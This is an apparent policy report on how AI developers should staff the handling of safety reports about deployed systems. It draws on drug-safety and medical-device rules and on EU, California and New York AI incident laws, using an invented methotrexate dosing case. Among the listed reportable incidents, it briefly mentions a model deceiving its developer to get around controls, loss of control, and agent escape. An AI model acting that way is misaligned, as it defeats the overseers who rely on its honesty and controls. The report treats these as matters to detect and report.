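# Roles and Staffing for Handling Safety Reports About Deployed AI Systems

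## What reports reach an AI developer and what has to happen to them

Testing before release catches some of an AI system's faults, but others appear only once many people use it for purposes that nobody at the company foresaw. For that reason, *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standing system, like those in medicine and aviation, through which companies and the public would report harm from AI to government. Much of the work falls to the developer, whose staff have to read the reports they receive, work out which ones matter and see that somebody acts on them.

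### Who sends reports

Users report problems through a feedback button or customer support. Outside researchers who probe systems for weaknesses send more technical reports, often to a security address. Businesses that build the developer's model into their own apps pass on what their users tell them. Employees report problems they notice in their work, and regulators or police write with questions.

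Some of the people harmed have never used the system. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, 2026) studied 15,555 health conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Of the health conversations from women in Nigeria, 11% concerned a dependent. One parent got advice not to screen an infant who had been exposed to tuberculosis.

People tend to report problems to the company they dealt with directly. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a European Commission poll on faulty consumer products in which 81% of those with a problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. If AI users behave the same way, a developer that sells model access to other companies will hear from many users only through those companies, or not at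 all.

Other reports are never sent to the developer, which finds them only if someone there has the job of looking. In August 2025 a medical journal published the case of a 60-year-old man with bromism, or bromide poisoning, who had changed his diet after consulting ChatGPT. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* recounts the case. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, now carries the journal article under the heading *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

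Many dangerous answers probably go unreported, because a user who mistakes a dangerous answer for a good one has no reason to complain. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used an AI model to rate conversations, and it rated roughly one in five as high-risk. They did not observe health outcomes or track complaints, so the figure measures risky answers, not injuries or reports.

### Flaw, hazard, incident and near miss

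The rest of this section uses an invented case. A man takes methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis, which patients with his condition take once a week. He asks a chatbot about his tablets, and it tells him to take his weekly dose every day, which can be fatal. Some days later, his daughter finds him with a fever and mouth ulcers and drives him to hospital.

The chatbot's tendency to give the daily schedule is a *flaw*, a condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows someone or something to violate a safety, security or other policy, whether or not harm has followed. Safety engineers would call it a *hazard*, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The father's poisoning is an *incident*, a real event in which an AI system contributed to harm, loss or a policy violation. If his pharmacist had caught the mistake before he swallowed anything, it would have been a *near miss*, an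 event that did not cause an incident but foreseeably could have. A *serious incident* is one grave enough that a given law requires the developer to report it to an authority.

Definitions of "incident" vary. Wei and Heim include near misses. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reserves the term for events that lead to harm, and its "hazard" can be an event as well as a condition. Two companies could therefore log the pharmacist's catch under different headings, and their incident counts would not be comparable.

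The choice also affects how many reports the team has to read. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. A team that accepts reports of near misses learns more but needs more staff hours.

### One report from inbox to fix

Handling the methotrexate report takes seven functions:

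- **Intake** receives and registers the report.
- **Triage** does the first sorting, by validity, severity and urgency, which decides who handles the report and how soon.
- **Domain expertise**, here a doctor or pharmacist, judges the danger.
- **Engineering** reproduces the flaw and repairs it.
- **Legal** works out what the law demands.
- **Communications** writes to the reporter and the public.
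- **The decision-maker** has the authority to restrict or withdraw the product.

These are kinds of work and not job titles. In a small company one person may do four of them.

**Intake.** The daughter types two angry sentences into the app's feedback form. Intake staff record the date, which can matter legally. Drug companies, for example, use *day zero* to mean the day they have enough information to start the reporting deadline. Staff also ask for missing details. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting form, cites developers who say they need the model, its version, the access route and the location, yet most existing forms capture only the model's name. The daughter will not know the version. If nobody is responsible for intake, her message stays among the billing complaints until a support agent apologizes and closes it.

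**Validity check.** Triage staff ask whether the report concerns the company's own system and describes something definite enough to look into. The daughter does not have to prove that the chatbot poisoned her father. If no one is responsible for this check, employees each apply their own standard or let every report through. Gailmard and colleagues warn that overly broad criteria make real threats harder to find among low-priority reports.

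**Merging duplicates.** A hospital pharmacist has also emailed the security address about the same patient, and the telehealth company whose app he used has opened a ticket with its account manager. Unless someone links the three reports, the developer counts three poisonings, or three employees each see one odd complaint. Drug regulators have specific guidance on this problem. *Exceptions and modifications to the EU guidance on good pharmacovigilance practices* lists a separate addendum on duplicate reports. The merged record should keep the details from every report, because the pharmacist has the blood results and the telehealth company knows the model version. Wei and Heim note that in the US database of aircraft collisions with wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that had also come from other sources.

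Reports about different patients also need to be grouped before anyone rates them. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) applies escalation criteria to past incidents. In a case of psychological harm from chatbots, no single interaction crossed the threshold for escalation, but the interactions together did.

**Severity rating.** Triage staff need access to domain experts, because a layperson may see taking a drug "daily instead of weekly" as a scheduling slip when a pharmacist would see a possible death. A rating is of little use unless it commits someone to act. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) uses a four-level scale from a US military safety standard. A catastrophic failure requires a halt to automated processing and immediate escalation, a critical one needs human review before the result is used, a marginal one gets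 periodic sampling, and software can handle or defer a negligible one. The scale is for failures inside automated processes, but a company could tie public complaints to fixed responses in the same way.

Raters also need to know who was asking. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had conversations re-scored using what each user had revealed earlier, and about one in four of those rated low-risk in isolation were then rated high-risk for that user. Ratings of fitness advice changed most. If nobody with medical knowledge is responsible for the rating, the most insistent complaints tend to be rated most severe.

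**Reproduction.** An engineer puts the father's question to the same model version many times, because its answers vary from run to run and one harmless answer proves little. The doctors in the bromide case did a simple version of this when they asked ChatGPT about removing chloride from the diet, and it suggested bromide again, without a health warning, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. A developer can test more thoroughly because it may still have the original conversation and can run hundreds of rewordings, with the pharmacist marking which answers are dangerous. If no engineer has time set aside for this, the report will be closed as "could not confirm".

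**Escalation.** Suppose the daily dose appears in 30 of 200 runs. The triage worker cannot switch off medical answers and needs a way to reach someone who can, even on a Sunday. If nobody is responsible for maintaining that route, a correctly rated report stays in the triage queue. OpenAI's published safety framework has a fast track for sending urgent reports to an internal advisory group, whose chair should then coordinate with the company's leadership. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores this escalation procedure at 25%, on the grounds that OpenAI does not specify what would be done about the risk itself.

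The decision-maker can leave the chatbot alone, add a warning, block dosage answers, go back to an earlier model version or withdraw medical advice. Every option has a drawback. Blocking dosage answers, for example, also blocks correct ones, including one that would have helped a patient catch an error on a label. The pharmacist, the engineer and the lawyer can advise, but if none of them has the authority to decide and nobody else is responsible for deciding, the chatbot will keep giving the daily dose.

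**Fix.** Engineers can put a filter in front of the model the same afternoon, but a filter for "methotrexate" will miss a brand name or a misspelling. Wei and Heim observe that developers can patch security weaknesses, whereas safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself. If the repair is left to whichever engineer is free, the filter will probably be the only fix.

Well before the fix is ready, the lawyer has to start working out whether the report describes a serious incident, under which law, and by what date the authority must be notified. If the lawyer waits for the engineers to finish, the deadline may pass during testing. Competitors' models may share the flaw, and Longpre and colleagues found that the person who discovers such a flaw currently has to notify each developer separately.

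**Reply to the reporter.** The first reply should go out early, while the daughter can still supply facts. After the bromide case, OpenAI referred Live Science to its terms of service and told The Jerusalem Post that it has safety teams working to reduce risks, but those replies were to journalists. The daughter needs to know whether anybody has looked at the answer her father got. If no one is responsible for telling her, she is unlikely to report another bad answer.

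Someone other than the engineer who made the repair checks that it worked by rerunning the questions, and repeats the check at each new release because a newer model may not be safer. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, the share of high-risk health conversations rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, though they could not fully separate the effect of the model from that of the period in which people used it. If nobody is responsible for this check, the case closes on the day of the patch and the flaw can return with the next version.

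### Functions, accountability and capacity

A company could mishandle the methotrexate report because it employs no medical expert. A company with all the necessary skills could still mishandle it if nobody is responsible for the whole process, from receiving the report to the final check. Even with the skills and a responsible person, a company could miss the report if it had forty thousand others unread.

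Problems of accountability and capacity have different remedies, supported by different evidence. A law requiring companies to name a responsible person shows where legislators wanted accountability to lie, but not how many staff that person needs. Workload studies measure hours, so they cannot determine who should make decisions. Two measures are often used to assess capacity: *utilisation*, the share of a team's available working time that incoming work takes up, and *precision*, the share of flagged items that prove real. When precision is low, staff spend most of their hours on false alarms.

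### What medicines can teach, and where the comparison fails

*Pharmacovigilance* is the monitoring of medicines for harm, especially after they reach the market. In the United States it developed in response to disasters. Gailmard and colleagues recount that more than 100 people died from an untested drug, Elixir Sulfanilamide, before Congress required evidence of safety in 1938, and that a 1962 law required companies to report adverse reactions. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) divides the work into five phases: collect, manage and analyse; review and assess; decide and act; communicate; monitor. The methotrexate report went through much the same phases.

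AI and drugs are also alike in that rare harms appear only in wide use and the company knows more about its product than any regulator does. But drug safety has records, rules and data that AI lacks. Its standard record, the *individual case safety report*, covers one suspected reaction in one patient. Reviewers search these reports for a *signal*, which is information suggesting a new or changed link between a product and a harm, strong enough to justify investigation. EU law requires each company to name a qualified person responsible for the whole safety system, and decades of practice have produced data on how long the work takes. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that chatbot health advice has no comparable monitoring.

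AI developers differ most from drug companies in how quickly they can fix a dangerous product. A drug company has to recall the drug from pharmacies and patients' homes, or persuade doctors to prescribe it differently. An AI developer can change a hosted model for everyone within hours. Delay is therefore harder to excuse, and an AI team needs engineers on call, while a drug-safety department mostly needs people who assess and write up cases. The AI developer may also have a record of the full conversation, but a drug company depends on what a doctor or patient remembers to mention.

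A drug can also keep its formula for decades while reports about it accumulate, whereas AI models change so often that the newest one has the least data. For example, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had between 30 and 282 health conversations per country for GPT-5.2, the latest model in their data.

Some reported failures are provoked on purpose. Researchers and attackers deliberately make chatbots fail every day, whereas patients seldom take a medicine to make it fail. The form designed by Longpre and colleagues therefore includes an early question on whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. Triage staff cannot discard a failure just because it was provoked, since it may still be real. They need security expertise to judge it, and they have to restrict who reads the report because it may contain working instructions for an attack.

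Finally, drug companies code each reaction with a shared medical dictionary, so reports of "mouth ulcers" from Lisbon and Oslo are counted together. There are several competing lists of AI harms, which Longpre and colleagues found largely incompatible. One developer may file the father's poisoning under health misinformation, another under physical injury, and a third under product quality, where nobody with medical training will see it.

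## What drug safety law demands of companies

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), the main EU law on medicines, requires companies that sell medicines in the EU to record every suspected adverse reaction that comes to their attention, from any country. They may not refuse a report because a patient sent it or because it came by email. The duty falls on the *marketing authorisation holder*, the company licensed to sell the product, and member states must penalise a company that neglects it.

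Two further texts add detail. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012* (2012) sets minimum standards for staff, records and audits. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the Heads of Medicines Agencies (HMA), the network of national regulators, explain how to comply in their *Guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2025). The introduction to the guidelines specifies that "shall" restates a legal duty and "should" introduces advice. Some well-known demands on drug companies, such as a safety contact who answers at any hour, are advice under this convention.

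These texts are being revised. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) amended the 2012 regulation, with most changes taking effect on 12 February 2026, and EMA says on its *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* page that it will update the guidelines to match. The directive is due to be replaced. According to The RegIntelHub Weekly, a regulatory newsletter, negotiators reached political agreement on new medicines laws on 11 December 2025, and a transition period will follow adoption of the final texts.

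### The qualified person

The directive requires the company to have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance (QPPV) "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. The QPPV must set up and maintain the safety system.

Module I of the guidelines, which Romania's medicines regulator published in English (ANM, 2013), contains most of the practical detail. The revision history from EMA and HMA shows no change to that module up to August 2025. *Update on the EU-Good Pharmacovigilance Practices (EU-GVP)* (Bahri, 2025) scheduled a new version for the second quarter of 2026 to incorporate the 2025 amendments, but those amendments do not change the legal requirements for the qualified person.

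**Qualifications.** The law does not require a particular degree, but the company must ensure that the QPPV has adequate theoretical and practical knowledge of pharmacovigilance. If the QPPV lacks basic medical training, someone who has it must assist them, and the company must document that assistance. Module I adds that the QPPV should know how to manage a safety system and should have, or have access to, expertise in medicine, pharmaceutical science, epidemiology and biostatistics.

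**Residence.** The QPPV must live and work in the EU, or in Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. National authorities may also ask for a local contact person who reports to the QPPV on safety matters. Since Brexit the UK has had its own rule. According to the official guide *Pharmacovigilance requirements*, the QPPV for UK products may live in the UK, the EU or one of the EU's associated countries, but a company whose QPPV lives abroad must also appoint a contact person in the UK.

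**Availability and deputy.** Module I recommends that the QPPV act as the single contact for regulators 24 hours a day. The law requires back-up arrangements for absences, and anyone who uses the QPPV's contact details should be able to reach the deputy. The QPPV should also be able to get information from the company's adverse reaction database at any time. If that takes a database specialist, the company has to include the specialist in its out-of-hours arrangements. The company therefore needs a rota of at least two people, and often more, to support one named QPPV.

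The company must give the QPPV enough authority to influence the quality system and the safety work. Under Module I, the QPPV should be able to change the safety system, trigger an audit and see the plan for correcting whatever an audit finds. If the company plans to buy another firm or a product, it should tell the QPPV as early as possible, while it is still investigating the purchase, because the acquired products will bring their own reports. The QPPV should also be able to request changes to the safety clauses of the contract.

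These powers cover the safety system, and the QPPV has less authority over the medicine itself. Module I gives the QPPV "input" into urgent restrictions, licence changes and warnings to doctors, and the job of passing relevant information to regulators, but it does not give the QPPV the power to withdraw a product alone. In the methotrexate example, the QPPV's counterpart at the chatbot developer would make sure that the report reached the decision-maker with a pharmacist's opinion attached, but somebody else could still decide to leave the dosage answers on.

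**Registration.** The company sends the national authority and EMA the QPPV's name and contact details, and must notify EMA immediately when they change. It keeps proof that the QPPV has registered with EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected adverse reactions.

A safety system can have only one QPPV, but the same person can serve several systems or companies if the workload allows. The QPPV may delegate tasks to qualified people under supervision, and the company must keep a list of the delegated tasks. A company may also contract out the role itself, but it remains legally responsible for the system in every case. The legal texts do not settle whether naming one person makes companies handle reports better.

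### Enough staff, and a file that describes them

The 2012 regulation requires companies to have "sufficient competent and appropriately qualified and trained personnel" but sets no minimum headcount or ratio of staff to products or reports.

An inspector can still check several things that go with adequate staffing. Managers and supervisors must have written job descriptions and appear on an organisation chart. Everyone who does safety work must receive initial and ongoing training, and the company must keep records of it. The company must also have instructions for emergencies, including how to continue work if normal operations fail. But a company can have complete job descriptions and still employ far too few people, and the shortage may become visible only when reports start to go in late. Performance indicators might reveal an overloaded team sooner, but they are optional.

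The documents come together in the *pharmacovigilance system master file*, a description of how the company's safety system works. It covers:

- the QPPV's responsibilities, CV, contact details and back-up
- the sites where staff collect, assess and enter cases
- the computer systems that hold safety data, and whether they are fit for the purpose
- the procedures for handling cases, weighing benefits against risks and telling the public
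- the work that contractors do.

An annex to the file lists the products, contracts, delegated tasks and audits, and a logbook records changes to the main contents over the past five years. The company must keep the file either where it does its main safety work in the EU or where the QPPV works, and must let inspectors see it there immediately.

The rule on records requires a company to be able to trace what it did to investigate a safety concern, how long that took, and what it decided, when and by what process. The company must keep the records for a medicine for as long as the licence lasts and for at least ten years afterwards. Under such a rule, the chatbot developer would need a dated record of who read the pharmacist's email and who chose a filter over withdrawing medical advice.

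Companies must also audit their safety systems regularly, using auditors who are not involved in the work they examine. The regulation sets no fixed interval because the frequency should depend on risk. The company must put a note of the main findings in the master file, where regulators can see it, and may remove the note only after fully correcting the problems.

The 2025 amendments tightened one of these duties and relaxed another. Audits must now together cover all the company's safety activities over a defined period, so a company cannot keep auditing only the departments that perform well. The master file now has to record only "major or critical" departures from procedure, whereas before it had to record any departure. The European Commission justified the second change as a way to reduce administrative work.

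### Outsourcing since February 2026

Drug companies may hire contractors for safety work, but the 2012 regulation already kept the company responsible for that work. The European Commission's amendments require the contract to describe each party's role clearly, oblige the contractor to exchange safety data with the company where relevant, set out how audits and inspections will work, and commit the contractor to accepting both. The contractor may subcontract the work only with the company's written consent, and the same terms then apply to the subcontractor.

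The company must audit its contractors according to the risk of the work they do, and regulators may now inspect them even if the contract omits the required terms. EMA and HMA have added this to their inspection guidance, Taylor (2026) reported in *Euro Roundup* in September, about seven months after the rule began to apply. The new guidance also lets inspectors decide case by case whether a remote inspection is enough, for example when a key site is outside the EU.

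Outsourcing removes some of a company's work but also creates new work, because staff have to negotiate the terms, approve further subcontracts, run the audits and follow up on the findings. A headcount that includes only the people who process cases would miss the staff who do this.

### What starts the clock

A reporting deadline needs a starting point, and drug safety law ties it to a short list of facts. Under the European Commission's amended wording, a case report must have at least:

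1. an identifiable reporter
2. an identifiable patient
3. a suspected adverse reaction
4. the medicine concerned.

Under Module VI of the guidelines, which covers case reports, a patient is "identifiable" if the report gives an age, a sex or a set of initials, even without a name. No one has to prove that the medicine caused the reaction, because the law covers *suspected* reactions.

Day zero is the day the company first has all four elements. Under Module VI, the company has them as soon as any of its personnel do, including sales representatives and contractors. If the reporting period began only when the safety department opened the message, a company could gain time by leaving its inbox unread. Weekends and public holidays count toward the period.

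Under the directive, the company must report serious cases from anywhere in the world to EudraVigilance within 15 days of day zero, and non-serious cases from within the EU within 90 days. A reaction is serious if it causes death, threatens life, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, leaves lasting or significant disability, or is a birth defect. Module VI adds other medically important events, which leaves some room for judgement.

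The 15-day limit is close to an international standard. It appears in E2D(R1), a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree common technical rules. Companies should submit urgent cases as soon as possible and within 15 calendar days of day zero, according to the text quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Fifteen days is therefore the outer limit, and companies are not meant to use all of it routinely. The guideline took effect in the EU on 18 March 2026, and EMA has told companies to apply it while Module VI awaits revision.

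### One case through the calendar

Suppose the hospital pharmacist in the earlier example, who wrote to the chatbot's developer, also contacts the company that makes the father's methotrexate. The rules still cover the case even though the father took the drug daily by mistake, because the directive includes harm from use outside the terms of the licence as well as within them.

On Friday 4 September 2026, one of the company's sales representatives visits the hospital, and the pharmacist mentions "a bad methotrexate case" on the ward. The representative has a reporter and a medicine, but no patient details or specific reaction, so the reporting deadline is not yet running. The company still needs to ask for the missing details, because the directive requires it to have procedures for obtaining accurate and verifiable data.

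On Sunday 6 September the pharmacist emails the company with the father's age, his symptoms and the dosing mistake. The email completes the four elements, so Sunday is day zero, even if nobody reads it until Monday. The hospital stay makes the case serious, and the report is due by Monday 21 September. Staff check for duplicates, code the reactions with the shared medical dictionary and have a medical reviewer assess the case. They file the report on Wednesday 16 September.

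On Thursday 24 September the hospital sends blood results that show bone marrow failure. Module VI treats new information as significant if it could affect the assessment or management of a case, and these results clearly could. The company must send EudraVigilance an updated report by Friday 9 October, because a new 15-day period began when it received the results. A message that only corrected a spelling mistake would not have started a new period.

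New information starts a new deadline for an update only if the company has already filed its first report. If the blood results had arrived on 14 September, before the company filed anything, they would have gone into the first report, which would still have been due on 21 September.

If the father had suffered only mild mouth ulcers and stayed at home, the company would have had 90 days to report the case, until Saturday 5 December. If it had then learned on 1 October that he had gone into hospital, the case would have become serious and the new report would have been due on 16 October. A team that sets non-serious cases aside for two months therefore still needs someone to read new messages about them every day.

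In the main version, one patient's case created two deadlines and would create a third if he died. Counting patients, or only first reports, understates the work.

### When a case cannot wait 15 days

If several hospitals found that a batch of tablets contained ten times the labelled dose, individual reports over the next fortnight would be too slow. The guidelines call such a problem an *emerging safety issue*, meaning one that may need urgent attention from regulators because it could have a major effect on patients, public health or the balance of a medicine's benefits and risks. The 2017 revision of Module IX asks companies to notify regulators as soon as possible, and within three working days of establishing that an issue meets this definition.

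The three-day limit starts when the company reaches its own conclusion, so a company with too few medical assessors could take weeks to do so after a report arrives and still comply. The individual reports would still be due as usual, which gives regulators some chance of noticing the problem themselves.

Companies must also weigh all the evidence on a medicine in periodic safety reports. For older licences that don't set a schedule, the directive's default is a report every six months for the first two years on the market, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. A company that plans to announce a safety concern publicly must tell regulators beforehand or at the same time.

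### The United States

US rules set the same deadline for a narrower set of cases. Under 21 CFR 314.80, the federal regulation on marketed drugs, a company has 15 calendar days to report a reaction that is both serious and *unexpected*, meaning that the drug's current labelling does not list it or it is more severe or specific than the labelling indicates. Significant follow-up information starts another 15 days, much as in the EU. The company includes other domestic cases in periodic reports, quarterly for the first three years after approval and yearly after that.

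US labelling for methotrexate already warns about mouth ulcers, bone marrow failure and deaths from taking the drug daily by mistake, so an American company would probably put the father's case in its next periodic report. Under the EU rule, the same case is urgent. The US approach produces fewer urgent reports, but someone has to judge correctly whether the label already covers each serious case.

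The limits are tighter for drugs still in trials. Under 21 CFR 312.32, the company running a trial has seven calendar days from first receiving the information to report an unexpected suspected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening. It has 15 days to report other suspected reactions that are serious and unexpected, counted from the day it determines that the case qualifies. EU trial rules also have a seven-day limit.

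US law has no equivalent of the QPPV. The company must report, but it can organise the work as it likes. The written rules of the two systems have nevertheless grown closer. In March, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the ICH guideline as *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data* (2026). The FDA's notice *E2B(R3) Data Standards; Regional Data Elements and Implementation Schedule* made the ICH's electronic standard for case reports compulsory from 1 October 2026. A company that sells in both markets can keep one record of the father's case, but it must still apply two tests of urgency.

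### Medical devices

EU law on medical devices also requires a named person. Article 15 of the 2017 Medical Device Regulation obliges a manufacturer to have a *person responsible for regulatory compliance* within its own organisation. Firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets may use someone from outside, if that person is permanently and continuously at their disposal. Larger device manufacturers therefore face a stricter rule than drug companies, which may contract out their QPPV whatever their size.

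The device rules are more specific about qualifications. The person needs a degree or equivalent in law, medicine, pharmacy, engineering or another relevant science plus a year's experience in device regulation or quality management, or four years of such experience. The job is wider than the QPPV's. It includes both checking that devices conform to the rules before release and making sure the firm monitors them and reports incidents afterwards. A manufacturer can divide the job among several people if it records in writing who is responsible for what. It may not disadvantage the person for doing the job properly, whether or not they are an employee. Article 10 of the medicines regulation, which covers the QPPV's knowledge and authority, offers no such protection.

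Deadlines for devices depend on how grave the event is, and the shortest is much shorter than anything for an individual drug case.

| Rules | What the company reports | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU, marketed medicines | Serious suspected reactions, worldwide | 15 days |
| EU, marketed medicines | Non-serious suspected reactions in the EU | 90 days |
| EU, marketed medicines | Emerging safety issues | 3 working days (guidance) |
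| US, marketed medicines | Serious and unexpected reactions, worldwide | 15 calendar days |
| US, drug trials | Unexpected fatal or life-threatening suspected reactions | 7 calendar days |
| US, drug trials | Other serious and unexpected suspected reactions | 15 calendar days |
| EU, medical devices | Serious threats to public health | 2 days |
| EU, medical devices | Deaths and unanticipated serious declines in health | 10 days |
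| EU, medical devices | Other serious incidents | 15 days |

A device manufacturer that cannot finish its investigation in time may send an incomplete first report and complete it later. If it is unsure whether an incident is reportable, it must still report within the time limit. These rules let staff meet a two-day deadline before the engineers know what went wrong, but many incidents then require a second report. The device regulation is under review, and in September 2026 Taylor described changes to it as still only planned.

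## What AI laws and official guidance demand of developers

Some AI reporting deadlines are far shorter than the 15 days a drug company usually has. The shortest, in California, is 24 hours. But AI laws are much vaguer about staff. Neither the EU nor California nor New York requires AI developers to appoint a counterpart to the QPPV. The closest equivalent is a voluntary EU code, whose signatories promise to put senior managers in charge of serious incidents and give them appropriate resources.

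The laws also set a high threshold for what developers must report, so a developer could receive thousands of safety reports in a year and not have to pass any of them to the authorities.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, imposes two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These providers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, "without undue delay", though the article sets no number of days. The article has applied since 2 August 2025, and the power to fine these providers took effect a year later, according to the amended dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113*.

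Article 73 binds providers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in recruitment, border control or medical devices. In both articles, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

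Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider has at most 15 days to report, or ten if someone has died. The limit is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries.

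These outer limits run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident or, "where applicable", the day the deployer (an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital) does. A hospital that waits a week before calling the developer may therefore have used up half the developer's time to report. Developers need staff to receive reports and contracts that oblige customers to pass them on quickly.

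The provider may send an incomplete first report and finish it later. It must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the problem. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who wants to try out a filter right away would therefore have to check with the lawyer first.

Article 73 formally became applicable on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable*. It covers almost no systems yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Stand-alone systems already on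 the market by the 2027 date will be exempt from the requirements unless someone substantially modifies them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The postponement also delays the Act's main provision on staffing. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have procedures for reporting serious incidents, manage their resources, and document the responsibilities of managers and other staff. The European Union's amending regulation lets smaller providers do this on a smaller scale if they are just as rigorous. Article 17 sets no headcount, like the drug rules, but it does not share their requirement that one person answer for the whole system.

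The amendments also changed who receives the reports. The AI Office will receive them from providers under its exclusive supervision. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), these are mainly companies whose product runs on their own general-purpose model, with exceptions that include AI in regulated products. Other providers report to national authorities. For AI medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and injuries are reported under the medical device rules.

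The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. Under the draft, a wrong medical analysis is reportable if it causes harm through a doctor's later decision, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. To recognise such a case, a developer needs someone with clinical training who can trace the patient's harm back through the doctor's decision to the AI's output.

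### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives model developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the commitments on incidents, and Meta refused to sign.

The code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts:

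- **Oversight** of the whole process, which the code suggests giving to a committee of the board.
- **Ownership**, which includes managing the response to serious incidents. The code suggests executives who run research or product development.
- **Support and monitoring**, for an executive such as a chief risk officer who does not run those activities.
- **Assurance** that the process works, for internal or outside auditors.

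The executive who manages the response to an incident may therefore also be responsible for the product that caused it. That executive can change the product quickly, which a QPPV cannot, but also has a commercial reason to play the incident down. The code relies on the other three roles to counter that incentive.

Signatories also promise the people in these roles appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. They separately promise to match the resources for handling an incident to its severity and the model's part in it. "Appropriate" is no more precise than the "sufficient" personnel required by drug safety law, but drug inspectors have documents to check.

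Under the incident commitment, signatories should look for incidents even when nobody complains, by checking news coverage, police reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They should also tell users and business customers how to report incidents. If the developer in the bromism case had been following the code, someone on its staff would have been responsible for finding the journal article.

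The code also defines "without undue delay" in days. The first report is due within 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. The developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final report within 60 days after that. A developer that took ten weeks to resolve an incident would file at least four reports.

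### California, New York and the federal gap

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury
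- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless it does so in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours.

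The law regulates governance more than staffing. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents and how their internal governance ensures that they do. They must also give employees who work on these risks an anonymous channel for warnings, send an employee who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and brief officers and directors every quarter. The law gives the daughter in the methotrexate case no such right to a reply. Merken and Scarcella (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, that fines can reach $1 million per violation.

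New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the beginning of 2027, after amendments that brought it close to California's law. It shortens the reporting limit to 72 hours. Governor Hochul's office said when announcing the law in December 2025 that this period starts when the developer determines that an incident occurred. The law also set up an office, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the rules. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, with the same limit and effective date. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that both states use essentially California's definition of an incident, and that no escape by an AI agent has yet clearly met it.

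No US federal law requires AI developers in general to report dangerous behaviour by their models, though other disclosure rules can apply. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires companies to tell people about certain leaks of personal data. But Merken and Scarcella point out that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell anyone if nobody has lost data or money or suffered harm to their health.

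| Rule | Applies from | What the developer reports | Clock starts when | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025 | Serious incidents involving the most powerful models | Not specified | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | August 2025 | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Developer learns of its model's involvement | 2 days |
| | | Serious cybersecurity breach | Same | 5 days |
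| | | Death | Same | 10 days |
| | | Other serious harm | Same | 15 days |
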